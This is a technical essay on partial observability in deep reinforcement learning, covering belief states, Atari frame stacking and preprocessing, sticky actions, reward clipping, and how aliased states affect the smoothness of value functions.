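# Partial observability in deep reinforcement learning: frame stacking, aliased states and non-smooth value functions

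## What does an agent lose when it cannot see the whole state?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. One of its best-known test beds is a collection of Atari 2600 video games, which the agent plays from the picture on the screen.

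The image an agent receives often omits part of the state, a problem called partial observability. A still image of a ball, for example, shows its position but not its speed. The common fix is to give the agent the last few images together, usually four, and treat them as the full state.

### States, actions and values

When nothing is hidden, the agent sees the environment's full state at each time step. The state is everything about the environment that affects its future. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

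The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$, where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward.

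The Markov assumption is that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so knowing the earlier states as well would not change their probabilities. More generally, an input has the Markov property if the future depends on the past only through that input and the action. The same game can therefore be Markov under one description and not under another.

We use a toy world from Kaelbling and colleagues, a corridor of four squares numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with a goal on square 3. The agent can go EAST or WEST. A move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent one square in the opposite direction. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. Their version has no rewards, so we add a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and a reward of 0 for everything else.

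What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, reaching the goal on the first move is worth 1, on the second 0.9, and on the third 0.81. Murphy (2025) points out in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* that a discount factor below 1 keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite in tasks that never end and also favours short routes.

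The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next:

$$V_\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\, V_\pi(s')$$

Take the policy "always go EAST". The Bellman equation turns into three small equations:

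$$V(1) = 0.9\,(0.9\,V(2) + 0.1\,V(1))$$
$$V(2) = 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1\,V(1)$$
$$V(4) = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9\,V(4)$$

Their solution is $V(1) = 0.87$, $V(2) = 0.98$ and $V(4) = 0.53$. Square 4 has a low value because going EAST from there runs into the wall, so the agent reaches the goal only when a move misfires. Going WEST on square 4 instead raises its value to 0.99. This policy is optimal, and its values satisfy a version of the Bellman equation that takes the maximum over actions instead of using the policy's choice.

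### When different states look the same

The repair assumes that the agent can tell square 4 from square 2. In the original corridor it can't. There are only two observations, one for the goal and one for every other square. Squares 1, 2 and 4 are therefore aliased states: different states that give the agent the same input. (If the inputs differ only slightly, by a few pixels say, the states are nearly aliased.)

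A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes this situation. It adds a set of observations $\Omega$ and an observation function $O$ to the MDP, giving the tuple $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$. $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The underlying process is still Markov, but the agent doesn't receive its state. Definitions vary slightly; Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the observation a function of the state alone and note that an MDP is the special case where this function returns the state itself.

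A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current input alone, so under partial observability it has to treat states that look the same identically, such as squares 1, 2 and 4 in the corridor. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, fixed rules from observation to action tend to trap the agent in loops, while choosing at random helps somewhat because the agent will sometimes pick the right action for its location. The agent needs memory to act really well.

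The principled form of memory is the belief state, a probability distribution over states given everything the agent has observed and done so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

Suppose the agent starts out equally likely to be on any of the three ordinary squares, goes EAST, and does not see the goal.

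| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal (3) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After EAST, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second EAST, still no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The second row is the sum in the formula, which applies the transition function to the old probabilities. Square 2, for example, gets 0.9 × 0.333 from square 1 and nothing from the other squares. The agent does not see the goal, which rules out square 3, and dividing by the remaining 0.667 makes the other probabilities sum to 1 again. The last row shows the result of a second update.

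By the last row, going WEST has a 68% chance of reaching the goal on the next move, and going EAST has a 22% chance. The current observation is the same as it was at the start, so the agent can infer that it should turn round only by remembering its two moves that did not reach the goal. A memoryless policy cannot use that history, which is why an optimal policy in a POMDP generally needs either the history or the belief state.

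The belief state is a sufficient statistic, which means that once the agent has computed it correctly, nothing else in the past adds information about the present state. Beliefs also evolve as a Markov process, so one can treat the belief as the state and have an MDP again. But updating the belief requires knowing the transition model $T$ and the observation model $O$, and Murphy describes computing the belief and the policy that goes with it as "wildly intractable". So practical agents use substitutes such as a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past, or a frame stack, which joins the last few observations into one input.

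A single frame of Pong shows where the paddles and the ball are but not the ball's velocity, as Hausknecht and Stone (2015) observe in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. A ball in mid-screen may be moving towards the agent's paddle or away from it, and the frame is identical in both cases. If it is moving towards the paddle, the agent may be about to lose a point, so the two states can have quite different values and require different moves.

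*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the deep Q-network, notes that many states of the Atari emulator are "perceptually aliased" if one has only the current screen. It therefore defines the state as the entire sequence of screens and actions so far. Each sequence is then a distinct state of a very large but finite MDP, and the standard theory applies. But histories of arbitrary length are awkward inputs for a neural network, so the network received only the last four preprocessed frames. Those frames keep the Markov property of the full sequence only if nothing earlier matters.

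Aliasing also makes "the value" ambiguous, since it can refer to the true value of a state, the best estimate from an observation, or a trained network's output. For the agent that always heads EAST, the true values of the three identical-looking squares are 0.87, 0.98 and 0.53. If the agent is equally likely to be on each and has only the current observation, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is their mean, 0.79, which is not the true value of any of them. A trained network's output may differ from 0.79 too. Hausknecht and Stone warn that, in general, estimating values from observations can be arbitrarily bad.

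### How agents learn values

An agent that knew $T$ and $R$ could solve the Bellman equation directly. Usually it knows neither, and has to estimate values from experience.

Temporal-difference learning does so one step at a time. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent adjusts its estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the quantity in the large brackets is the temporal-difference error. The target $r + \gamma V(s')$ contains an estimate, and updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn before an episode ends, but it also carries mistakes in $V(s')$ over to $V(s)$. With a separate table entry for every state, the method converges to the correct values under suitable conditions, but Murphy notes that it can diverge when a neural network replaces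 the table.

Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode ends and uses the return the agent collected as the target. The target contains no estimates, so there is no bootstrapping and no leak of that kind. However, the target is noisy because a return adds up many random rewards along one trajectory, and two runs from the same state can give very different totals.

The parameter λ (lambda) sets a mixture of the two. One can define the target backwards from the end of the episode:

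$$G^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma\,\big((1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\,G^\lambda_{t+1}\big)$$

At λ = 0 this is the temporal-difference target, and at λ = 1 it is the Monte Carlo return. If all estimates in the corridor start at zero and the agent walks from square 1 to square 2 to the goal, the target for square 1 is 0 with λ = 0, because the estimate for square 2 is still zero. The target is 0.45 with λ = 0.5 and 0.9 with λ = 1.

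A deep Q-network learns action-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards; for the optimal policy, acting well then just means picking the action with the highest number. The network of Mnih and colleagues took in a frame stack $x$ and put out one value for each available action, of which there were between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Training reduced the squared gap

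$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a') - Q(x,a)\big)^2$$

over transitions that the algorithm drew at random from a memory of past play. So the network bootstraps, and it does so from stacks, not from states. It worked strikingly well for the time. With one architecture and one set of training settings for seven games, it beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three.

An actor-critic agent learns a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). Training uses the critic's estimate as a baseline, making an action more likely if it turns out better than the estimate and less likely if it turns out worse. Training the policy on raw returns without a critic is possible, but the updates are very noisy, and a learned baseline reduces that noise. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, evaluates an action by summing the temporal-difference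 errors that follow it, with later errors weighted down by powers of γλ.

In both designs, a network computes values from its input. Unlike a table, which keeps a separate entry for every input, the network uses the same weights for all of them, so an update for one input also shifts the estimates for inputs that resemble it. This lets the network generalize to screens that were not in its training data, which helps greatly as long as similar inputs have similar values.

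### The 2018 claim

Thodoroff, Pineau and colleagues (2018) questioned that condition in *Temporal Regularization in Markov Decision Process*. Their paper mainly presents a technique for steadying value estimates by pulling each one towards estimates made earlier on the same trajectory. They tested it on Atari games with PPO agents that took the previous four frames as the state.

In the discussion, they remark that the Markov property rarely holds in practice, and give the four-frame convention as an example. When one treats a POMDP as fully observable, they write, "it may no longer be possible to assume that the value function is smooth". A smooth function is, roughly, one that gives nearby points similar values. Their reason is that two intrinsically different states may have similar observed features, which leads to "highly different values for states that are nearby in the state space".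 "State space" must mean the space of inputs here, since these agents use the frame stack as their state.

Thodoroff and colleagues word this claim cautiously, with a "may". They give a one-sentence illustration and cite a 1994 paper by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan on learning without state estimation, but they do not prove the claim. Their experiments measured game scores and errors in value estimates, not the smoothness of any value function. They also do not specify whether they mean the true value function over hidden states, the best estimate that four frames allow, or the function the network ends up with.

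## When do four stacked frames capture the state of an Atari game?

Thodoroff and colleagues gave the four-frame Atari input as an example of one that lacks the Markov property. Whether it lacks that property depends on what information reaches the agent in those frames and on what a game stores in memory but doesn't show on screen.

Most of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a software framework that *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced. The ALE passes the agent's actions to Stella, an emulator of the Atari 2600 console, and passes images and rewards back. Researchers then process those images in several steps before feeding them to the network.

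### From the screen to the network's input

The emulator produces 60 images a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in a palette of 128 colours. Four steps reduce the amount of data.

The first is action repeat, also called frame skip. The agent picks an action, and the emulator repeats it for four frames before the agent picks again, which makes 15 decisions a second. Mnih and colleagues did this because running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so the agent can play roughly four times as many games in the same time.

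Skipping frames can make objects disappear. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that Atari games sometimes draw an object only on every other frame, because the slow fade of 1970s television screens hid the gaps. In Space Invaders, Mnih and colleagues found that a skip of four made the lasers invisible, so they used a skip of three for that game alone. If a laser appears only on even-numbered frames, an agent that receives every fourth frame sees either only even-numbered frames or only odd-numbered ones, while an agent that receives every third frame alternates between the two. For an agent that sees only odd-numbered frames, the lasers are a hidden part of the state, and stacking four of those frames doesn't reveal them.

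Later agents add a second step to deal with flicker. They take the pixel-by-pixel maximum of the last two of the four frames, so a bright object in either frame appears in the result. Machado and colleagues call flicker "the most benign form of partial observability" in the ALE. Taking the maximum has small drawbacks, since a moving bright object shows up in two places at once, and a small, fast, dark object on a bright background can vanish.

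The third step converts the image to greyscale, which turns two colours of equal brightness into the same grey. It also shrinks the image from 33,600 pixels to 7,056 (84 by 84).

The last step joins the four most recent processed frames into one input. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives a skip of four, a stack of four and a maximum over two frames as the current defaults. Counting back from the newest emulator frame, number 0, the agent receives the following:

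| Place in the stack | Emulator frames it combines | Age when the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 and −1 | 0 to 17 ms |
| Second | −4 and −5 | 67 to 83 ms |
| Third | −8 and −9 | 133 to 150 ms |
| Oldest | −12 and −13 | 200 to 217 ms |

The four action repeats together last 16 frames, or 0.27 seconds, and half of those frames never reach the agent.

Four stacked frames span about a quarter of a second, which is enough to show velocity. If a ball is 8 pixels further right in one processed frame than in the one before, it is moving at 2 pixels per emulator frame. A third frame shows whether it is speeding up. But the stack has no information about an object that left the screen half a second ago, or about a timer that the game never draws. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes stacking as practical only where the relevant history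 is short and the observations are fairly small.

### The condition that a stack has to meet

Write $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ for everything the agent has observed and done up to step $t$. A stack of the last $k$ observations has the Markov property if, for every history that can occur and every action $a_t$,

$$\Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_{t-k+1}, \dots, o_t, a_t) = \Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

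If the agent can predict the next observation and reward as well from the last $k$ observations as from the full history, it can treat each stack as a state. The next stack is the current one with the oldest frame dropped and the new one added, so the stacks form an ordinary MDP and the usual theory applies to them.

In a weaker version of the condition, the input also includes the last $k-1$ actions. In the corridor from the previous section, four identical observations could come from repeated moves EAST or repeated moves WEST, and only the actions change the relative probability of squares 1 and 4. Atari images often reveal the actions, though this is not guaranteed. For example, a paddle that has just moved up shows that the agent pressed "up".

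The condition can hold even if the stack does not identify the full state. For example, a byte of memory that never affects the picture or the reward can stay hidden. A good score does not show that the condition holds. Suppose a hidden switch doubles all future rewards. The best action is the same either way, so an agent can play perfectly without knowing the switch's position, even though the true values differ by a factor of two.

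Machado and colleagues point out that the original Atari console had no source of randomness, and that in almost all games the same sequence of actions from the start always leads to the same outcome. In the unmodified ALE, the full history therefore determines the next frame and reward exactly, and a stack of frames has the Markov property only if it does too. An enemy whose arrival depends on a timer that isn't shown on screen would violate this condition, even if the arrival looks random to a human player. Agents usually begin each game with a random number of idle actions, from 0 to 30, but this creates at most 31 possible starting points, which a long history can help to tell apart.

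### Are the games fully observable given four frames?

Hausknecht and Stone write that the console's 128 bytes of working memory fully describe the state of a game. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) also counts the emulator's registers and timers as part of the state, although Machado and colleagues note that the memory and the joystick input are enough to infer the next emulator state.

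A stack of four frames has 28,224 pixel values, about 220 times the number of bytes in the Atari's memory. A stack is therefore more than large enough to encode the state, but aliased states are still possible.

Hausknecht and Stone accept that many Atari games are POMDPs when the agent receives a single frame, but argue that many of these become MDPs when it receives four. They could not identify any game that remained partially observable with four frames among the 49 in DeepMind's 2015 study of the deep Q-network. Outside that set, they acknowledge one exception, the Atari version of Blackjack, which hides the dealer's cards, but the ALE did not support it at the time.

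Their evidence is thin for such a broad claim. They describe no procedure for checking the games, and one sentence after saying they were "unable to identify any", they state that the games are fully observable. It is plausible that four frames usually show what a player needs for the next decision, but the claim that 49 deterministic games all meet the strict condition would need much more support.

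Four frames may not capture the state of at least one of the 49 games, *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game with many rooms that shows only one room at a time. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017), it requires long-term planning that involves "the memorization of temporarily unobservable game states". The survey doesn't support this with an experiment or specify what the player has to remember. Still, the claim contradicts the idea that four frames always suffice.

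Mnih and colleagues plot the trained network's value estimate over 30 frames of *Seaquest*, in which the player steers a submarine. The estimate jumps after an enemy appears at the left edge, peaks as the agent's torpedo is about to hit, and then returns to roughly its starting level. If the emulator's state already fixed the enemy's arrival, the true value, computed from that state, would have risen gradually before the enemy appeared, as the reward drew nearer. The jump could mean that the four frames held no sign of the enemy, but it could equally mean that they did and the network had not learned to use it.

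Researchers could test the strict condition directly, because they can read the emulator's memory, which *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) uses to analyse trained agents. They would search recorded play for two moments with identical stacks but different memory contents, restore the emulator to each, and send both copies the same actions. A single pair with different later images or rewards would show that the stack is insufficient in that game. Finding no such pair would be weaker evidence, since the search might have missed one. Neither Hausknecht and Stone nor Castro reports a test of this kind.

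### Castro's argument and his ablation

Castro's main concern is that researchers connect their mathematics to their benchmarks too loosely. They define algorithms for MDPs and then test them on the ALE as if the screen were the state. He argues that each ALE image is an observation, which makes the ALE a POMDP, and that frame skipping, pooling and stacking are ways of coping with partial observability.

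*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* suggests that a POMDP is perhaps the most natural model of an Atari game. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) presents the four-frame stack as a way to account for partial observability. *The act of remembering* (2020) makes Pong and Seaquest partially observable by giving the agent only one frame.

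This contradicts Hausknecht and Stone less than it might seem to. Castro classifies the environment before any stacking, and they agree with him about single frames, but their claim is about the input after stacking. The ALE can be a POMDP while the four-frame stacks of a particular game satisfy the Markov condition.

To support his view, Castro trained a deep Q-network on Atari-5, a set of five games that other researchers had chosen to represent the whole suite, and varied the frame skip and the stack size one at a time. He ran each setting with five random seeds and plotted mean performance with 95% confidence intervals. Frame skip and stack size both had a large effect on performance. He takes this to suggest that the ALE is not an MDP, at least if we treat the screen as the state.

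With that qualification the conclusion is right, but the single frame of Pong is enough to establish it without the ablation. Sensitivity to stack size is weak evidence on the open question of whether four frames leave out anything relevant. A drop in performance from four frames to one shows only that one is too few. An improvement from four to eight or more would be better evidence, but still not conclusive. Changing the stack size also changes the number of inputs to the network and how hard it is to train, so performance could rise or fall even if the extra frames carried no new information. A network might also fail to use the information in a longer stack, so unchanged performance wouldn't show that four frames are enough.

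The frame-skip results are even harder to interpret. Changing the frame skip would affect even an agent with access to the full state, because it changes how often the agent acts. It also changes how far ahead the agent plans. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a reward one second away keeps 86% of its value at a skip of four (15 decisions) but only 55% with no skipping (60 decisions). To isolate the effect of memory, an experimenter would have to adjust the discount factor as well.

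The skip also changes the memory problem. *Self-Attentive Associative Memory* (2020) compared two agents with built-in memory on an Atari game at several skips. Without skipping, a game lasted up to 9,000 steps, so the agents had many observations to store. At a skip of 32, they had few observations but had to relate frames that were far apart in time. Both agents scored perfectly at the standard skip of four, and the one with the more elaborate memory had its clearest advantage at 32. An agent's need for memory therefore depends partly on the skip the experimenter chooses, and a result at one skip may not hold at another.

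*AtariBench* (2026), a benchmark in which vision-language models play Atari games, also treats play as partially observable and supplies much more history than four frames. By default, its prompts combine the current frame with clips of recent play and of moments when the player gained a reward or lost a life. This design is for a very different kind of player, so it does not show that a deep Q-network needs the same history.

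### Clipped rewards

Scores vary widely between Atari games, which makes it hard to train on all of them with the same settings. Mnih and colleagues therefore changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, and left zeros alone. They evaluated the agents on the original scores. They also warned that this clipping could hurt performance, because the agent can't distinguish large rewards from small ones.

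Suppose one route through a level earns a single reward of 1,000 points and another earns two rewards of 10 points each. Without discounting, the routes have clipped values of 1 and 2, so an agent that learned perfectly would take the second route and collect 20 points.

Castro treats reward clipping as another kind of aliasing. A reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 may come from very different game states, but the agent receives the same number for both. He concludes that the rewards, like the states, are partially observable.

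Unlike a missing frame, reward clipping hides information about the objective, and the problem remains even if the agent can observe every byte of memory. Clipping also can't break the Markov condition, because a stack that is enough to predict the original reward is enough to predict the clipped one. It can make the condition hold where it otherwise wouldn't, for instance if the only hidden variable is a bonus multiplier that changes the size of positive rewards.

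With clipped rewards, two very similar inputs may have the same value even if one leads to 10 points and the other to 1,000. The network then has no jump to learn between them, although there is a large jump in the value measured in game points.

### Sticky actions

Because the ALE is deterministic, an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm they call the Brute, which keeps a tree of the histories it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally tries a random action. It doesn't need to generalise between images. Under an earlier evaluation protocol, it outperformed the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games.

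To discourage this, they added sticky actions to the ALE. At each emulator frame, the environment ignores the agent's choice $a$ with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the action it executed last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. When the agent chooses a new action with a frame skip of four, the previous action therefore persists through the first frame with probability 25%, through the first two with probability 6.25%, and through all four with probability 0.4%.

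The previously executed action is now part of the state, because it affects the next frame and the 128 bytes of game memory do not necessarily record it. Machado and colleagues intended this, as they wanted noise that is "minimally non-Markovian" with respect to the environment. Their example is *Q\*bert*, in which the player hops around a pyramid and a single wrong action can send the character over the edge. An agent about to land near the edge can switch to doing nothing, and the old action will probably have stopped repeating before it can make the character fall. The safety of the landing therefore depends on which action the emulator executed last.

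A frame stack contains images but no actions. The images often reveal the last action, but a paddle already pressed against a wall looks the same whether the last action was "up" or nothing at all. Adding the agent's last chosen action to the input would remove nearly all of this ambiguity, because the emulator has switched to that action by the end of a four-frame repeat with probability 99.6%.

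Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and a deep Q-network on five games with and without sticky actions. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training, after 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Deep Q-network, deterministic | Deep Q-network, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
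| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores fell sharply, while the deep Q-network's changed by about as much as they varied between runs. So a hidden variable can violate the Markov condition while barely affecting the average score, at least in these five games. Average scores are weaker evidence about individual value estimates, which could still be far off in the few situations where the previous action decides whether the agent loses a life.

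## Why can hidden state make a value function non-smooth?

Thodoroff and colleagues' claim is about the values of individual inputs, not average scores, so assessing it requires measuring how fast values change between inputs.

### Lipschitz continuity

A function $V$ is Lipschitz continuous if some constant $L$ satisfies

$$|V(x)-V(y)| \le L\, d(x,y)$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$, where $d(x,y)$ is the distance between them. The constant limits steepness. With $L = 10$, moving the input by 0.01 can change the value by at most 0.1.

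Only finitely many Atari frame stacks are possible, and any two different ones are at least some minimum distance apart, so every value function over them is Lipschitz for some $L$. In practice, it matters whether this holds for a modest $L$.

Whether a value function is smooth depends on how we measure the distance between states. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) gives two extreme cases. If all different states are 1 apart, every bounded function is Lipschitz, but no state has close neighbours to learn from. If all states are at distance 0, only constant functions are Lipschitz. For a network that computes with pixel values, a natural choice is the Euclidean distance between frame stacks, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel in one frame by 1% of the brightness range then moves the stack by 0.01.

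A small $L$ makes a function easier to learn because each example narrows down the function's value over a wider range of nearby inputs. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and the estimates must be within 0.1 of the true value. With $L = 1$, five evenly spaced examples are enough. With $L = 100$, it takes 500. The number grows much faster with $L$ when the input has more dimensions.

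Le Lan and colleagues tested this idea on 100 randomly generated MDPs with 200 states each. They revealed the optimal action-values of some states and gave each remaining state the values of its nearest revealed neighbour. The method generalised with three distances under which the optimal action-values are continuous. With a distance that lacks this property, the average error fell only linearly as they revealed more states.

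That experiment used no neural network, but networks have a related limitation. A network with the usual activation functions has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants, so it needs large weights somewhere to fit a steep function.

Thodoroff and colleagues also suggest that a smoother value function would be easier for a deep network to learn, by analogy with convex optimisation, where convergence speed depends on a smoothness constant. The analogy is loose because that constant describes how the training objective changes with the network's weights, not how the value function changes with its input.

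### When the agent sees the whole state

With no hidden state, smooth rewards and transitions can guarantee a smooth value function. Suppose the expected reward under a fixed policy is Lipschitz with constant $L_r$. The transitions must satisfy a similar condition, which requires a distance between probability distributions.

The Wasserstein distance $W(P,Q)$ is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn $P$ into $Q$. If the environment and the policy are deterministic, as *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes in its analysis of smoothness, it is just the distance between the two next states. The condition on transitions is

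$$W\big(P(\cdot\mid s),P(\cdot\mid t)\big) \le L_P\, d(s,t)$$

for all states $s$ and $t$. Two balls flying side by side at the same velocity stay equally far apart, which corresponds to $L_P = 1$. If small differences grow from step to step, $L_P$ is above 1.

When $\gamma L_P < 1$, the value function is Lipschitz with constant

$$L_V = \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_P}$$

To prove this, start from $V_0 = 0$ and apply the Bellman equation again and again. Suppose the estimate $V_n$ has constant $K_n$. Take two states $s$ and $t$, and pair up their possible next states in the way that gives the smallest average distance. The values in each pair differ by at most $K_n$ times the distance between them, and that distance averages at most $L_P\,d(s,t)$. The next estimate therefore has constant

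$$K_{n+1} = L_r + \gamma L_P K_n$$

Starting from $K_0 = 0$, this gives $L_r$, then $L_r(1+\gamma L_P)$, and so on. These are the partial sums of a geometric series that converges to $L_r/(1-\gamma L_P)$. Every estimate therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_r/(1-\gamma L_P)$, and so does their limit, the value function.

*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) uses the same conditions for optimal values. The conditions still work with a maximum over actions because the maximum of several functions is no steeper than the steepest of them.

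At the discount factors that Atari agents use, a small increase in $L_P$ can remove the guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_P = 1$, the constant is $100L_r$. With $L_P = 1.01$ it is $10{,}000L_r$, and with $L_P = 1.02$ the series diverges and there is no bound. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) proves a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the series stops and the constant is always finite. The constant can still be large. Without discounting, 100 terms with $L_P = 1.1$ add up to about $138{,}000L_r$. These are upper limits, and the actual value function may be much flatter. For example, it is zero everywhere in a game with no rewards, even if the dynamics are chaotic.

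The condition on transitions also involves the policy. For a fixed policy, Le Lan and colleagues require $\gamma L_P(1+L_\pi) < 1$, where $L_P$ now describes the environment alone and $L_\pi$ limits how fast the action probabilities change with the state. They prove that a deterministic policy with discrete actions can be continuous over a connected state space only if it always takes the same action. A Pong agent that switches from "up" to "down" at some ball position therefore breaks the condition, and the value of its policy can jump there. If the action-values are continuous, the optimal value does not jump where the best action changes, because the two actions are equally good there.

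Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, prove a related result, their Theorem 3.1, without requiring $\gamma L_P < 1$. They measure the difference between two transition distributions by adding up the differences in probability over all next states, which is twice the total variation distance. If this sum is at most $L_P\,d(s,t)$ for every action and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the action-values of any policy have constant

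$$L_Q = L_r + \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

No value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ in size, so a small change in the next-state probabilities changes the expected next value only slightly, even if neighbouring next states have very different values. For the state values to be Lipschitz, the policy must also be smooth, which adds $L_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ to the Lipschitz constant.

But this condition on transitions is much harder to meet without noise. In a deterministic environment, the sum of differences is 2 whenever the next states differ. If moving a ball by 0.001 changes where it goes next, $L_P$ is at least 2,000, and smaller movements raise this bound without limit. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in the ball's next position, $L_P$ is about 8. Pendulum, a simulated swing-up task that Bukharin and colleagues describe as naturally smooth, has deterministic dynamics, so it can meet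 the Wasserstein condition but not the one in their theorem. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) recommend the Wasserstein distance for continuous spaces, partly because it accounts for the geometry of the state space.

### A cue at the start of a corridor

These theorems apply to frame stacks only if the stacks are Markov states and their own rewards and transitions are smooth. Hidden state can break both requirements.

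In one example, an agent takes ten moves to walk through a corridor, and its only action is to move forward. A light in the first frame is green or red with equal probability, then goes out. The last move gives a reward of +1 if the light was green and −1 if it was red. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

The full state is the position and the colour. If the distance between two states is the number of squares between them, plus 1 if their colours differ, the true value function is Lipschitz with $L = 2$, which is quite smooth.

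After eight moves, with two left, the true value is +0.9 or −0.9. The stack now holds the sixth to ninth frames, which no longer include the cue. The input is identical in both cases, so any function of the stack gives them the same estimate. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is 0, which is off by 0.9 in both cases.

Now suppose that the light leaves a trace: after a green light, one pixel of the stack is 1% brighter. The two inputs are 0.01 apart, and in principle the stack reveals the colour. A value function that is exact at both inputs has to change by 1.8 over a distance of 0.01, so

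$$L \ge \frac{1.8}{0.01} = 180$$

The two outputs of a function limited to $L = 10$ can differ by at most 0.1. Since the true values differ by 1.8, the two errors add up to at least 1.7, so at least one of them is 0.85 or more. The best such function outputs +0.05 and −0.05, which is only slightly better than always outputting 0.

If two inputs are a distance $d$ apart and their true values differ by $g$, the same argument gives a worst error of at least $(g-Ld)/2$, as long as this bound is positive.

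| Distance between the two inputs | Best estimates from the input | $L$ needed to match them | Smallest possible worst error with $L = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 and −0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.9 and −0.9 | 18 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | +0.9 and −0.9 | 180 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

### Exact and near aliasing

The best estimate therefore gets steeper without limit as the trace fades (near aliasing), but becomes flat when the trace disappears (exact aliasing).

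The flattening comes from averaging. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, define the value of an observation $X$ as the average value of the hidden states behind it:

$$V^\pi(X) = \sum_s P^\pi(s\mid X)\,V^\pi(s)$$

Here $P^\pi(s\mid X)$ is the long-run probability that the hidden state is $s$ when the agent observes $X$. If the light were green three times in four, the best estimate in the corridor would be 0.45. The best estimate is an average of the hidden states' values, so exact aliasing can't push it outside their range. The estimate can still jump between neighbouring inputs if the mix of hidden states behind them differs sharply. Where the agent's choices affect which states it visits, the probabilities also depend on the policy, so the best estimate for the same input can change during training.

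Noise produces intermediate cases. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.005 above some average after a green light and 0.005 below it after a red one, and the camera adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $x$ is the measured difference from the average, Bayes' rule gives the best estimate

$$\hat V(x) = 0.9\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{0.005\,x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

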